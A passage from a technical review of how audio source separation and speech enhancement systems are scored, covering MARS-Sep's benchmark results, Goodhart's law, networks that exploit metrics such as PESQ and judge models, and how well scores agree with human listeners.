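where Q is the embedding of the wanted sound, Q_N that of the unwanted one, and α the strength of the correction. A user who hears a typewriter could ask OmniSep for tap dancing and against typing. The case study used only the positive query, so it doesn't show whether the new training is better than simply giving the old system more information.

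### The benchmark averages

Most of the paper's evidence comes from VGGSOUND-clean+, a set of cleaner clips from a large collection of online videos. These are the results for text queries:

| System | SDR (dB) | SIR (dB) | CLAP score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPSep-NIT | 2.71 ± 0.87 | 4.58 ± 1.37 | 7.97 ± 0.94 |
| AudioSep | 6.26 ± 0.87 | 8.69 ± 0.90 | 8.21 ± 0.96 |
| OmniSep | 6.70 ± 0.66 | 9.04 ± 0.98 | 8.98 ± 0.89 |
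| MARS-Sep | 6.91 ± 0.68 | 9.14 ± 1.00 | 9.03 ± 0.94 |

MARS-Sep comes first in all three columns, but its lead over OmniSep is small: 0.21 dB in SDR, 0.10 dB in SIR and 0.05 points in CLAP score. If the CLAP percentages are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, the CLAP lead is 0.0005 in cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues say they report either standard deviations or 95 per cent confidence intervals, but don't specify which these are. Either way, the two systems' ranges overlap almost completely. The averages alone can't show whether the gains are due to chance. Both systems processed the same clips, so a clip-by-clip comparison could detect a small but consistent difference.

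With other kinds of query, MARS-Sep didn't always remove more of the unwanted sound than OmniSep. Its SIR was slightly lower for audio queries (11.63 against 11.65 dB) and for queries that combined text, image and sound (10.65 against 10.76 dB). These differences are tiny, but the paper's argument is about interference, so SIR is the score that should improve.

The four systems in the table also rank in the same order by SDR and by CLAP score. If signal-level and semantic measures were badly at odds, we'd expect the rankings to differ. One pair does change places on a second benchmark, MUSIC-clean+, which consists of solo and duet instrumental performances. For text queries, OmniSep has a higher SDR than AudioSep (12.37 against 11.23 dB) but a slightly lower CLAP score (5.41 against 5.48). The CLAP difference is much smaller than the spreads of about 1 point, so the reversal is weak evidence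 for the dilemma. Even a clear reversal would show only that the two measures disagree, and listeners would have to decide which one is right.

Zhang and colleagues also give two different CLAP scores for MARS-Sep with text queries on the same music benchmark, 5.18 ± 0.01 in one table and 6.18 ± 0.93 in another. MARS-Sep has the best SDR of the four systems, but its CLAP score would be the worst if the lower figure is right and the best if the higher one is. The higher figure is probably correct, since its spread is close to 1, like all the others in that column.

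### A version that seems to do nothing

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the method with and without reinforcement learning, and with and without the tuned encoder, to find out which part helps. This kind of comparison is called an ablation.

| Training | Encoder | SDR | SIR | SAR | SI-SDRi | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating masks (OmniSep) | original | 6.70 | 9.04 | 13.61 | 4.38 | 8.98 |
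| Reinforcement learning | original | 6.71 | 9.04 | 14.08 | 4.50 | 8.96 |
| Imitating masks | tuned | 0.75 | 1.41 | 87.13 | 0.00 | 5.48 |
| Reinforcement learning (MARS-Sep) | tuned | 6.91 | 9.14 | 13.73 | 4.55 | 9.03 |

The version that imitates masks with the tuned encoder has an SAR of 87.13 dB, far above the rest. Its SI-SDRi is 0.00, with a spread of 0.00, so the output was no closer to the reference than the mixture was, apparently on every clip. Its SDR and SIR are near zero.

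We'd expect these scores from a system that returns the mixture unchanged. This is an inference the authors don't make, but the unprocessed mixture that Huang and colleagues scored for *ZeroSep* had the same pattern. The mask was probably close to 1 in every cell.

Zhang and colleagues instead say that tuning makes the encoder more sensitive to meaning, that the conventional training objective then fails to enforce clean separation, and that reinforcement learning is therefore indispensable. But a model that returns its input looks more like a failed training run. Beating it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is better than mask imitation that works. A fairer comparison would repeat the run with other settings until the model separated something.

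The other rows don't show much benefit from reinforcement learning alone. The paper says it improved every measure even with the original encoder, but in the table the SIR is unchanged and the CLAP score is 0.02 lower. In a separate experiment, the authors replaced MARS-Sep's tuned encoder with the original one. This appears to be the same configuration, but the SDR was 6.59 dB and the CLAP score 8.56, both below OmniSep's. If the two configurations were the same, the CLAP score varied by 0.40 between experiments, eight times MARS-Sep's lead over OmniSep.

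The apparent failure provides a useful baseline. If that version returned the mixture, then a system that does no separation gets a CLAP score of about 5.48 on this benchmark. OmniSep scores 3.50 points higher than that, and MARS-Sep scores 0.05 points higher than OmniSep.

### Pushing harder on the reward

Training on a semantic measure carries the same kind of risk as training on SDR. A model may find outputs that earn a high reward but aren't what the user wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues mention this risk and say tuning the encoder reduces it. They also varied the weight of the KL penalty, which limits each update, in experiments with queries that combined text, image and sound.

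| System | SDR (dB) | CLAP score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSep | 7.79 | 8.85 |
| MARS-Sep, no KL penalty | 7.43 | 9.63 |
| MARS-Sep, KL weight 0.1 | 7.93 | 9.22 |
| MARS-Sep, KL weight 0.2 | 7.69 | 9.19 |

Without the penalty, the CLAP score rises by 0.41 points and the SDR falls by 0.50 dB, to below OmniSep's SDR. The spreads are about 0.9 points for CLAP and 0.7 dB for SDR, so the pattern could be partly chance, but both changes are larger than MARS-Sep's lead over OmniSep on text queries.

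The freer version may have removed more of the unwanted sound while making small changes to the waveform that no listener would mind. Or it may have learned to produce sounds whose embeddings lie close to the query's while damaging the recording. The CLAP model is separate from the ImageBind encoder that supplies the reward, which makes the second explanation less likely, but both models learned by matching sounds with text and may have similar weaknesses. Neither score shows which explanation is right, and the listener study, which compared OmniSep with MARS-Sep, didn't include the freer version.

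### Ten listeners

Because the CLAP score might be biased, Zhang and colleagues also ran a listener study. Ten people without audio expertise each made 100 judgments on a sample of 100 pairs of queries and sounds. Each time, they saw or heard the query and listened, in random order, to the clean target and an output from either OmniSep or MARS-Sep. They rated how well each recording matched the query from 1 to 5, then chose the better match.

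| Recording | Mean rating | Chosen over the clean target |
|---|---|---|
| Clean target | 4.76 ± 0.20 | – |
| OmniSep | 3.42 ± 0.51 | 15.4% |
| MARS-Sep | 3.57 ± 0.48 | 23.2% |

Both results favour MARS-Sep. Its rating gain of 0.15 is about a ninth of the gap between OmniSep and the clean target. The listeners' choices are stronger evidence. If the 1,000 judgments were split evenly, listeners chose OmniSep's output over the clean recording 77 times out of 500 and MARS-Sep's 116 times out of 500. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the judgments were independent. They were not fully independent, because the same ten people made all of them and several people judged the same clips, so the real uncertainty is larger. Comparing the two systems' outputs directly would have been more informative than comparing each with the clean target.

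The listener ratings are the paper's best evidence that the new training improves something people can hear, and they don't depend on any embedding. But listeners judged only how well a recording matched the query, not whether an unwanted sound remained or the wanted one was damaged. A recording of tap dancing with faint typing behind it still matches "the sound of tap dancing" rather well. The paper also doesn't compare the ratings with the SDRs of the same outputs, which would test the metric dilemma directly by showing how often listeners preferred the output with the lower SDR.

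## Why training and selecting on a score can widen the gap

Researchers train systems to raise a score, as Zhang and colleagues did with MARS-Sep's embedding reward, and pick the highest-scoring of several candidates. Both practices favour outputs that do well on the proxy, including those that do so for reasons the user doesn't care about.

### Hedging between two sounds

Suppose one cell of the spectrogram contains a click, and the network can't tell whether it is a tap or a keystroke. It puts the probability of a tap at p. For simplicity, assume that the cell belongs entirely to one sound or the other, and set its energy to 1. If the click is a tap, the correct mask value is 1, so a mask value of m gives a squared error of (1 − m)². If it is a keystroke, the correct value is 0 and the squared error is m². The expected error is

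E(m) = p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m²

To find the minimum, set the derivative to zero:

−2p(1 − m) + 2(1 − p)m = 0, which gives m = p

The best mask value is the probability that the cell belongs to the wanted sound. When that probability is 0.6, a mask value of 0.6 gives an average error of 0.24 of the cell's energy, compared with 0.40 for keeping the whole cell and 0.60 for silencing it.

But if the click was a keystroke, a mask value of 0.6 lowers it by only 4.4 dB, so it is still easy to hear. If it was a tap, it loses the same 4.4 dB. To lower a keystroke by 20 dB, the mask value has to be 0.1, which means the network must assign a probability of 90 per cent to the click being a keystroke. For 40 dB, the probability must be 99 per cent. A network that minimises squared error perfectly will therefore leave some typing in the output wherever the source of a click is uncertain, which will happen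 often because typing and tapping both consist of clicks.

OmniSep's cross-entropy loss leads to the same hedge. If the cell has the same weight in both cases, its expected loss is −p log(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − m), which is also lowest at m = p.

SDR behaves differently in one important case, because it is a logarithm that researchers compute for each clip and then average. If a clip contains thousands of separate doubtful cells, their errors add up before the logarithm, and the total is usually close to its expected value. Hedging on every cell then still gives nearly the best SDR. But sometimes a single doubt covers the whole clip. Suppose a system has to extract one of two equally loud voices, and it has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one. If it makes the chosen voice 20 dB stronger than the other, its SI-SDR is 20 dB when it is right and −20 dB when it is wrong, and the mean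 is

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 dB

If a model is 60 per cent sure which of two voices is the target and hedges by mixing them at amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 3.5 dB when the likelier voice is the target and −3.5 dB when it isn't, for a mean of only 0.7 dB. Squared error favours this mixture, but mean SI-SDR favours outputting the likelier voice alone, even though that returns the wrong person in 40 per cent of clips. A user might also prefer one clean voice to a mixture, but would want to know how often it is the wrong voice.

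The logarithm also means that halving a clip's error power adds 3 dB whether the clip was almost clean or barely separated. Training can therefore raise the mean by improving clips that already sounded fine.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

A half-volume click is a compromise between two possible recordings and may resemble neither. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved a general result about such compromises in image restoration, the task of recovering an original image from a noisy or blurred one.

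They assume that the damaged image leaves real doubt about the original. *Distortion* is the average difference between the restored image and the original, by whatever measure the researcher chooses. *Perceptual quality* means how closely the restored images, as a group, follow the statistics of natural images. If the match is perfect, even an ideal observer can't tell restored images from real ones. Blau and Michaeli then ask how good the match can be if the distortion is at most D:

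P(D) = the smallest d(p_X, p_X̂) for which E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the original, X̂ the restored image, Δ the measure of difference, and d the distance between the two distributions, so a lower P is better. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows. Under a mild condition on d, the curve is also convex, so it is steepest where distortion is lowest. An algorithm already on the curve can reduce its distortion further only by producing outputs that look less natural, or at best equally natural. No choice of Δ removes this limit, although the trade-off can be milder for some measures than others.

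For squared error, they also show that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum error, an increase of 3 dB. An algorithm can achieve this quality within that limit by picking at random among the possible originals, in proportion to their probability. In the click example, it would keep the whole click with probability 0.6 and silence it otherwise, so the output would contain either a full click or none, as a real recording would. The expected error is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, twice the hedge's 0.24.

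But the random choice is wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for always keeping the click. Perceptual quality in this sense doesn't depend on picking the right sound. Blau and Michaeli note that an algorithm could ignore its input, return random natural images and still have perfect perceptual quality. Likewise, if a benchmark requests each of two voices equally often, a system that always returns the wrong voice produces outputs with exactly the right statistics. The theorem helps to explain why low-error outputs can sound smeared or dull, but not why a system extracts the wrong source.

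The tradeoff also matters mainly for systems near the limit. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging images. Near the limit, algorithms with lower distortion tended to produce less natural-looking images, but further away, distortion and naturalness could improve together. A higher SDR may therefore make a weak separation system sound better but may not help a strong one.

### Picking the highest score

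Selection doesn't change any system, but it can still widen the gap between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a researcher trains many versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest SDR. Measure each version's proxy score M and its value to the user G in standard deviations from the average version, and let r be the correlation between them. If M and G are jointly normal, then

E[G | M = m] = r × m

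A version that is 2 standard deviations ahead on the proxy is expected to be 2r standard deviations ahead on the goal, or 0.6 if r is 0.3. Individual versions vary around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or about 0.95, so the version has roughly a 26 per cent chance of being worse than average for the user.

The more candidates the researcher tries, the further the winner's score runs ahead of its value:

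| Candidates | Winner's expected lead on the proxy | Expected lead on the goal (r = 0.3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Performance on the intended goal still improves, but much less than the score does. A researcher who knows nothing else about the candidates should choose the one with the highest score.

This reassuring conclusion depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the result changes with how often the proxy and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If such large differences are much more common than under a normal distribution, the highest scores may come mostly from errors in the proxy. Selecting more strongly on the proxy can then fail to improve the goal, or even make it worse.

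### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can make it an unreliable measure of the goal.

The selection arithmetic describes *regressional* Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Choosing a high score therefore also means choosing noise that happened to raise it. If a researcher trains the same network from 20 random starting points and publishes the best test result, part of that result's lead over the other runs is luck on those particular test clips. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure.

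In *extremal* Goodhart, training or selecting on the proxy pushes it into a range where it no longer has its usual relationship with the goal. Among ordinary separation systems, a higher SAR means less damage to the sound, but a system that returns the mixture unchanged can have the highest SAR of all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate.

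*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Systems with a higher SDR usually leave less typing noise in the output, but turning down the volume of an unseparated mixture can also raise its SDR.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. Suppose a contest ranks entries by SDR, and a team cares mainly about winning. The team might submit the average of five models' outputs even if one of the five sounds better alone, because averaging often lowers the squared error.

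### A model that learned to raise PESQ

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, tested what happens when a network trains on a flawed score. They worked on speech enhancement, the task of removing noise from speech. They used PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a formula that compares a recording with a clean reference and predicts how listeners would rate it. A standards body adopted it in 2001 for telephone systems and has since withdrawn it, but enhancement researchers still use it widely.

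The experimenters trained the same type of network, with about 30 million parameters, on different objectives. One version minimised the squared error of the waveform. Another, the "PESQetarian", maximised a version of PESQ that they could use directly in training. They tested both on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of noisy speech. DNSMOS, in the table below, is a *judge model*, which researchers trained on listeners' ratings to predict how people would rate a recording. It needs no reference.

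| Output | PESQ | SI-SDR | DNSMOS | Words a recogniser got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy speech | 1.97 | 8.4 dB | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 18.8 dB | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | −19.8 dB | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art. Ten audio experts then rated ten clips from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had produced each output. They rated the PESQ-trained model worst, below the unprocessed noisy speech, probably because of the high-pitched artefacts it added. They preferred the model trained on squared error, so the experiment is a reason for caution about maximising PESQ, not evidence that signal-level training always sounds bad.

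De Oliveira and colleagues also trained a third version to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as low as possible, to expose PESQ's loopholes. This version put a loud click at the start of each recording. They also tried adding a click without a network, by replacing the first sample of each noisy file with 666, far outside the normal range of −1 to 1. The average PESQ rose to 3.46, which would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

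The trick works because PESQ matches the volume of the two recordings before comparing them. The click has so much energy that PESQ badly overestimates the volume of the noisy recording and therefore underestimates its faults. PESQ doesn't penalize the click itself, because the next step multiplies the first sample, which contains the click, by zero. A more robust volume estimate fixed this flaw in the training version of PESQ, but the PESQetarian also exploited others.

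The listener test was small, and the experimenters warn that the loopholes a network finds depend on its random starting point. Still, they got a similar result without a network when they directly adjusted the audio samples in six recordings. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while SI-SDR fell from 8.49 to 0.54 dB.

### Training on judge models

More recent work often trains systems on scores from judge models instead of PESQ. The results vary a lot between judge models, even though learning from human ratings might seem to make them harder to exploit.

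Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*, tested a system that extracts one person's voice from a mixture of two. They had it generate 16 candidate outputs for each mixture, ranked these by DNSMOS, and trained it to make the top candidate more likely and the bottom one less likely. The average DNSMOS rose from 3.121 to 3.257, but the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose from 12.9 to 16.9 per cent (one passage of the paper gives 16.1). This share reached 31.6 per cent with more training, and exceeded 80 per cent with a weaker limit on how far the system could change.

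Peng and colleagues' spectrograms of one example show that the system erased the short bursts of sound in consonants. The researchers think DNSMOS penalizes these bursts as if they were distortion. That is plausible, but one example isn't enough to establish it.

They then ranked the same candidates by how close their embeddings were to the clean reference's. This lowered word errors to 12.3 per cent and left DNSMOS almost unchanged. Surprisingly, ranking by word errors didn't reduce them. The embedding result is encouraging, but they evaluated 15 training settings for each method, so some of the small gain may come from picking a good one. They also didn't run a listening test.

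Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, measured how easily the ratings of four judge models can be inflated. They trained small networks to alter recordings by a fixed amount so as to raise the predicted rating. They counted an attack as successful if the rating rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure got worse. The attacks succeeded on 90 per cent of recordings for NISQA, 21 per cent for SSL-MOS, 14 per cent for DNSMOS and 6 per cent for UTMOS.

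Alavi and Williamson also trained a small speech enhancement system to raise its SSL-MOS rating. The rating rose by 0.26 points, while PESQ fell by 0.23 and SI-SDR by 6.1 dB. NISQA and UTMOS rose too, so a researcher who checked the result against either would have been falsely reassured. But they didn't run a listening test, and part of the drop in SI-SDR could reflect inaudible changes to the waveform.

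Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) face the same uncertainty in *FlowSE-GRPO*. When they trained an enhancement system on DNSMOS alone, its score rose from about 3.36 to 3.59, a value they call "implausible". They then added two measures to the reward, one for how closely the speaker's voice matched the reference and one for how closely the speech content did. All three scores improved, and they concluded that combining the measures had eased the problem. But DNSMOS still reached 3.549, only about 0.04 below the value they had called implausible. Without ratings from listeners, it's hard to tell how much of either rise was a real improvement in quality.

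In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) had 21 listeners compare pairs of outputs from five versions of an enhancement system. The version trained only on DNSMOS won about a third of its comparisons with the original system, so the extra training seems to have made it sound worse.

### When a higher score also sounds better

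Berdoz and colleagues also trained a version on the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and the share of words that a recogniser got right. In the same test, listeners preferred it to the original 71 per cent of the time. Erasing consonants is less likely to raise this sum, because it lowers the share of words recognised. The sample was small, though. Each rater heard ten pairs, which gives about 21 votes for each of the ten possible comparisons, so 71 per cent is roughly 15 votes to 6.

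*Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. They used UTMOS to rank 32 candidate outputs for each recording and trained an enhancement system to prefer the best ones. The UTMOS rating rose from 3.91 to 4.17 on speech without echo and from 2.03 to 2.86 on speech with echo. Twenty volunteers then compared the old and new systems' outputs on 30 clips without echo. The new system received 378 votes to the old one's 222 and won on 23 of the 30 clips, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

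Training on one judge model can therefore make speech sound better to people. But it also made the speaker's voice slightly less like the original on the recordings without echo, where the similarity between the embeddings of the output and the clean speech fell from 0.691 to 0.667. The listeners judged naturalness and comfort, so they had no reason to penalise this change, though someone who wanted to recognise the speaker might.

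Li and colleagues limited the pressure on the score by training for only 400 steps and keeping the system's original training loss alongside the new one. Without the original loss, UTMOS rose further, to 4.21, but voice similarity fell to 0.651. In *Using RLHF to align speech enhancement approaches to mean-opinion quality scores*, Kumar, Perrault and Williamson (2024) similarly found that they needed to keep a squared-error loss to improve several measures together. The choice of judge model probably also matters. UTMOS was the hardest of the four to inflate in Alavi and Williamson's tests, although the version that Berdoz and colleagues trained on UTMOS alone did no better than roughly even against the original.

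For separation itself, the favourable evidence comes mostly from scores. In *FlowGRPO for Vocal Separation*, Zuo, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a system that extracts singing from music. The reward combined SI-SDR, a comparison of spectrograms, and ViSQOL, which predicts perceived quality. SI-SDR rose from 5.93 to 7.05 dB, but PESQ, which wasn't part of the reward, rose only from 2.08 to 2.11. None of the five reported measures got worse, but the team tested only 50 mixtures and didn't have people listen to and judge the results.

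*Soloist* (2026) moves further from signal-level scores by training a voice separation system on real recordings that have no references. A judge model ranks several outputs by whether each contains a single voice, whether together they cover everything said, and how good they sound. The ranking also includes the unprocessed recording, so the system can't earn a good reward by returning its input unless the judge ranks that above real attempts at separation. The researchers also have the judge rank the outputs in reverse order and discard groups whose ranking changes too much. This removes unstable judgments, but a judge that consistently misses a faint second voice would still pass.

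## How well the scores agree with listeners

The networks that exploited PESQ had been trained to do so. A score that can be exploited may still rank ordinary systems correctly, and researchers can check this by playing the outputs to people and comparing their ranking with the score's. The most useful evidence comes from music, because studio recordings provide a clean reference for each instrument.

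### Three kinds of listening test

In an *opinion score* test, people hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and researchers average the ratings. In one variant, listeners hear the clean reference first and then rate the degradation, from 1 for "very annoying" to 5 for "inaudible". These tests are simple to run, but one person's 3 may be another's 4, and a five-point scale makes it hard to distinguish two good systems.

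In a *MUSHRA* (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) test, listeners get all the versions of a clip together, compare them with a labelled reference, and score each from 0 to 100. Two of the versions are controls. The hidden reference is an unlabelled copy of the clean recording, so a listener who gives it a low score probably isn't paying attention. The anchor is a copy that the researchers have degraded, often by removing the high frequencies, and should score low.

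In a *pairwise* test, the listener hears two versions and picks the better one. People can often choose between two recordings to which they would give the same rating of 4, but their choices don't show how large the difference is, and comparing every pair among five systems requires ten comparisons. For *Music Source Separation via Stem Discovery* (2026), 13 people in soundproof booths heard a song and two separated versions of one instrument, then picked the better separation. One of the competing systems was SAM Audio, which takes text queries.

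The question matters as much as the format. In the MARS-Sep study, for example, listeners judged only the match with the query.

### Ratings of fifty songs

Jaffe and Burgoyne (2025) ran a large MUSHRA listening test in *Musical Source Separation Bake-Off*. They took ten seconds from each of the 50 songs in the test set of MUSDB18, a standard music collection that divides every song into four *stems*: vocals, drums, bass and "other" (the remaining instruments).

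They compared two recent neural networks, HTDemucs and SCNet, with an older one, Open-Unmix. They also included an oracle, which applies an ideal mask computed from the clean references. For vocals only, they added REPET, an older method that looks for repeating patterns in the music.

The listeners were not experts. Jaffe and Burgoyne recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and gave them €5 for a session of about half an hour. The volunteers used their own equipment and needed at least one year of musical experience, according to the paper's account of the method (its introduction gives two years). Four checks tested whether they were paying attention:

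- The hidden reference had to score more than 10 points above the anchor.
- The hidden reference had to score at least 90.
- A listener's ratings had to have a standard deviation of at least 20 points.
- The time spent on a stem had to be reasonable, for example between 20 and 213 seconds.

The test produced 5,889 stem ratings. Each rating seems to be one person's scores for every version of one stem, since that would mean about 29 people rated each of the 200 stems. Only 40 per cent of the ratings passed all four checks. Jaffe and Burgoyne kept those that failed no more than two, about 92 per cent of the total, and report that their overall findings were the same when they used only the ratings that passed all four.

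They then compared each person's ranking of the outputs with the ranking by each score, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that the listener and the score order alike, and D the number that they order oppositely. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs ordered alike is

C / (C + D) = (1 + τ) / 2

The paper's tau values must be ordinary taus, because some of them are negative. The paper describes tau as the proportion of pairs ordered alike, which can't be negative.

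| Score | Vocals | Drums | Bass | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDR | 0.316 | 0.165 | 0.086 | 0.273 | 0.211 |
| SI-SDR | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.084 | 0.277 | 0.190 |
| SI-SAR | 0.246 | 0.240 | 0.116 | 0.271 | 0.218 |
| CLAP distance | 0.000 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

SDR therefore agrees with an individual listener on about 66 per cent of pairs for vocals, 64 per cent for other instruments, 58 per cent for drums and 54 per cent for bass, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

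SI-SAR, the scale-invariant version of SAR, has the highest average agreement with listeners, but it beats SDR by only about a third of a percentage point in the share of pairs on which they agree. Jaffe and Burgoyne recommend SI-SAR particularly for drums and bass. On drums, it agrees with listeners on 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent for SDR. On bass, however, the original SAR did better than SI-SAR (0.181 against 0.116), although Jaffe and Burgoyne state the opposite in the text of their paper.

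The last row of the table uses embeddings. The *Fréchet audio distance* treats the embeddings of a recording as a cloud of points, and compares the centre and spread of the output's cloud with those of the reference's cloud:

d = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + trace(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

Here μ and μ̂ are the two averages, and Σ and Σ̂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the points spread. With embeddings from a CLAP model trained on music, this distance agreed with listeners about as well as any other score on drums and bass, but its tau on vocals was zero. With four other embedding models, tau on vocals was negative. Two of those models were trained on speech, and Jaffe and Burgoyne had expected them to do well on vocals.

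### How high could tau go?

The bass outputs differed less in quality than the others, which may partly explain why SDR's tau was only 0.086. Even the recent systems produced rather poor bass. If four outputs sound about equally bad, a listener's ranking of them is close to arbitrary, and no score can predict it. But SAR and the CLAP distance both reached about 0.18 on the same outputs, so the rankings were partly predictable, and the similar quality can't fully explain SDR's low tau.

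Tau also falls when listeners disagree with one another, because Jaffe and Burgoyne calculated it separately for each person. Suppose an individual agrees with the majority on a share *a* of pairs and the score agrees with the majority on a share *q*. If their departures from the majority are independent, the individual and the score agree on

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

If *a* is 75 per cent, a score that always matches the majority agrees with an individual on only 75 per cent of pairs, which gives a tau of 0.5. SDR's 66 per cent on vocals would then mean that it agrees with the majority on about 82 per cent of pairs. For bass, it would agree with the majority on 59 per cent.

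The 75 per cent figure is invented, because Jaffe and Burgoyne don't report how well their listeners agreed. Judging from their vocal results, individual rankings may have been noisy. Five versions make ten pairs, and four of those involve REPET. If SDR and every listener had put REPET last, they would have agreed on all four of those pairs but on only about 2.6 of the other six, fewer than the three expected by chance. So either many listeners didn't put REPET last, or SDR ordered the remaining systems badly, perhaps by placing the oracle too high. Listeners didn't prefer the oracle to the recent networks, even though it had access to the answers.

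Another test gives a rough idea of how much listeners disagree. In *Correlations Between Objective and Subjective Evaluations of Music Source Separation*, Rumbold, Tzanetakis and Pardo (2024) paid people online to rate 450 separated stems from 1 to 5. Ten people rated each stem, with no reference to compare it with. A typical listener's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the average ratings. But each average includes the listener's own rating, so ten people guessing at random would reach about 0.32. A correlation of 0.5 with the average implies that any two listeners' ratings correlate at only about 0.17.

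In that test, the correlation between SDR and the average ratings was between −0.30 and 0.03, depending on the stem and the question. Rumbold and colleagues conclude that none of the scores they tried predicts human opinion well. The weak correlation may be due as much to the listening test as to SDR. More than a quarter of the surveys came from people in surroundings they called "somewhat noisy" or worse, and in 78 of the 450 completed surveys the ratings tended to go in the opposite direction to the average. The volunteers rated all five systems similarly and liked the lowest-ranked one best, although it was 4.1 dB below the top system on a public leaderboard. Jaffe and Burgoyne's listeners, who had a reference to compare with, clearly preferred recent systems to older ones.

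Namballa and Fuentes (2026), in *Spacing Out*, report a more encouraging figure, but it shows only limited agreement among listeners. In their pairwise test of music separation for headphones, a majority of listeners chose the same option in 73 per cent of conditions. Listeners had three options (either output, or no difference), and there seem to have been only three or four listeners per condition on average. If they chose at random, three listeners would produce a majority 78 per cent of the time, and four would do so a third of the time.

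### The same ratings, averaged

Averaging over listeners removes much of the noise. In *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations*, Bereuter and Sontacchi (2026) averaged the bake-off ratings in this way. They left out REPET, which gave them 800 average ratings, one for each combination of four systems, four stems and 50 songs. They calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1 but usually gives larger values than tau.

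| Score | Vocals | Drums | Bass | Other | All stems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDR | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| SI-SAR | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| SI-SIR | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| MERT distance | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

If the data were normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.69 would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5, meaning that SDR would match listeners' ordering for 75 per cent of pairs. The drums correlation of 0.31 would mean a match for about 60 per cent. SDR looks considerably better here, at least on vocals, and drums have replaced bass as its worst stem.

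Some of the improvement may arise because Bereuter and Sontacchi pooled the songs, whereas Jaffe and Burgoyne compared only versions of the same ten seconds of music. If every system does well on a quiet ballad and badly on a dense rock song, the ballad outputs get both higher SDRs and higher ratings. This raises the pooled correlation but doesn't help a researcher choose a system for either song.

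The bottom row of the table uses MERT, a model trained on music without human labels. The distance is the mean squared difference between the output's embeddings and the reference's, moment by moment. It agreed with listeners better than SDR did on every stem, including vocals, where Jaffe and Burgoyne had found embedding distances useless. The contrast may be due to the different embedding model or to the pooling of songs. Calculating tau for MERT within each song would help separate these explanations.

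### Do artefacts matter more than leakage?

Jaffe and Burgoyne also asked which kind of error matters more to listeners. They gave interference a weight *w* and artefacts the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, and combined the two energies:

10 × log₁₀(‖s_target‖² / (‖e_interf‖^(2w) × ‖e_artif‖^(2(1 − w))))

This equals *w* times the SI-SIR plus (1 − *w*) times the SI-SAR. They varied *w* from 0 to 1 and plotted tau.

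The paper's text and caption contradict each other about the result, and each also contradicts itself. The text says that tau falls as the weight moves from interference to artefacts, yet concludes that artefacts drive the ratings more. The caption says that tau falls as the weight moves from artefacts to interference, yet concludes that interference predicts the ratings better.

The two ends of the curve show which kind of error predicts the ratings better, because *w* = 0 gives plain SI-SAR and *w* = 1 gives plain SI-SIR. The paper's table of scale-invariant scores lists average taus of 0.218 for SI-SAR and 0.071 for "SI-ISR". That label is almost certainly a misprint for SI-SIR, the only other error ratio the paper defines. SI-SAR is ahead on every stem, by 0.246 to 0.007 on vocals and by 0.116 to 0.084 on bass. The curve therefore supports the text's conclusion and the caption's direction,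 which is that artefact energy predicts these ratings better than interference energy does. SI-SAR is also ahead of SI-SIR on all four stems in Bereuter and Sontacchi's averaged data.

But this doesn't quite show that listeners mind processing damage more than leakage. If a snare drum leaks into the vocals for one bar and not the next, most of the leaked energy can count as artefact, as with the one keystroke in ten that survived. SI-SAR may predict ratings well partly because it also penalises uneven leakage, which a listener would describe as hearing drums in the vocals.

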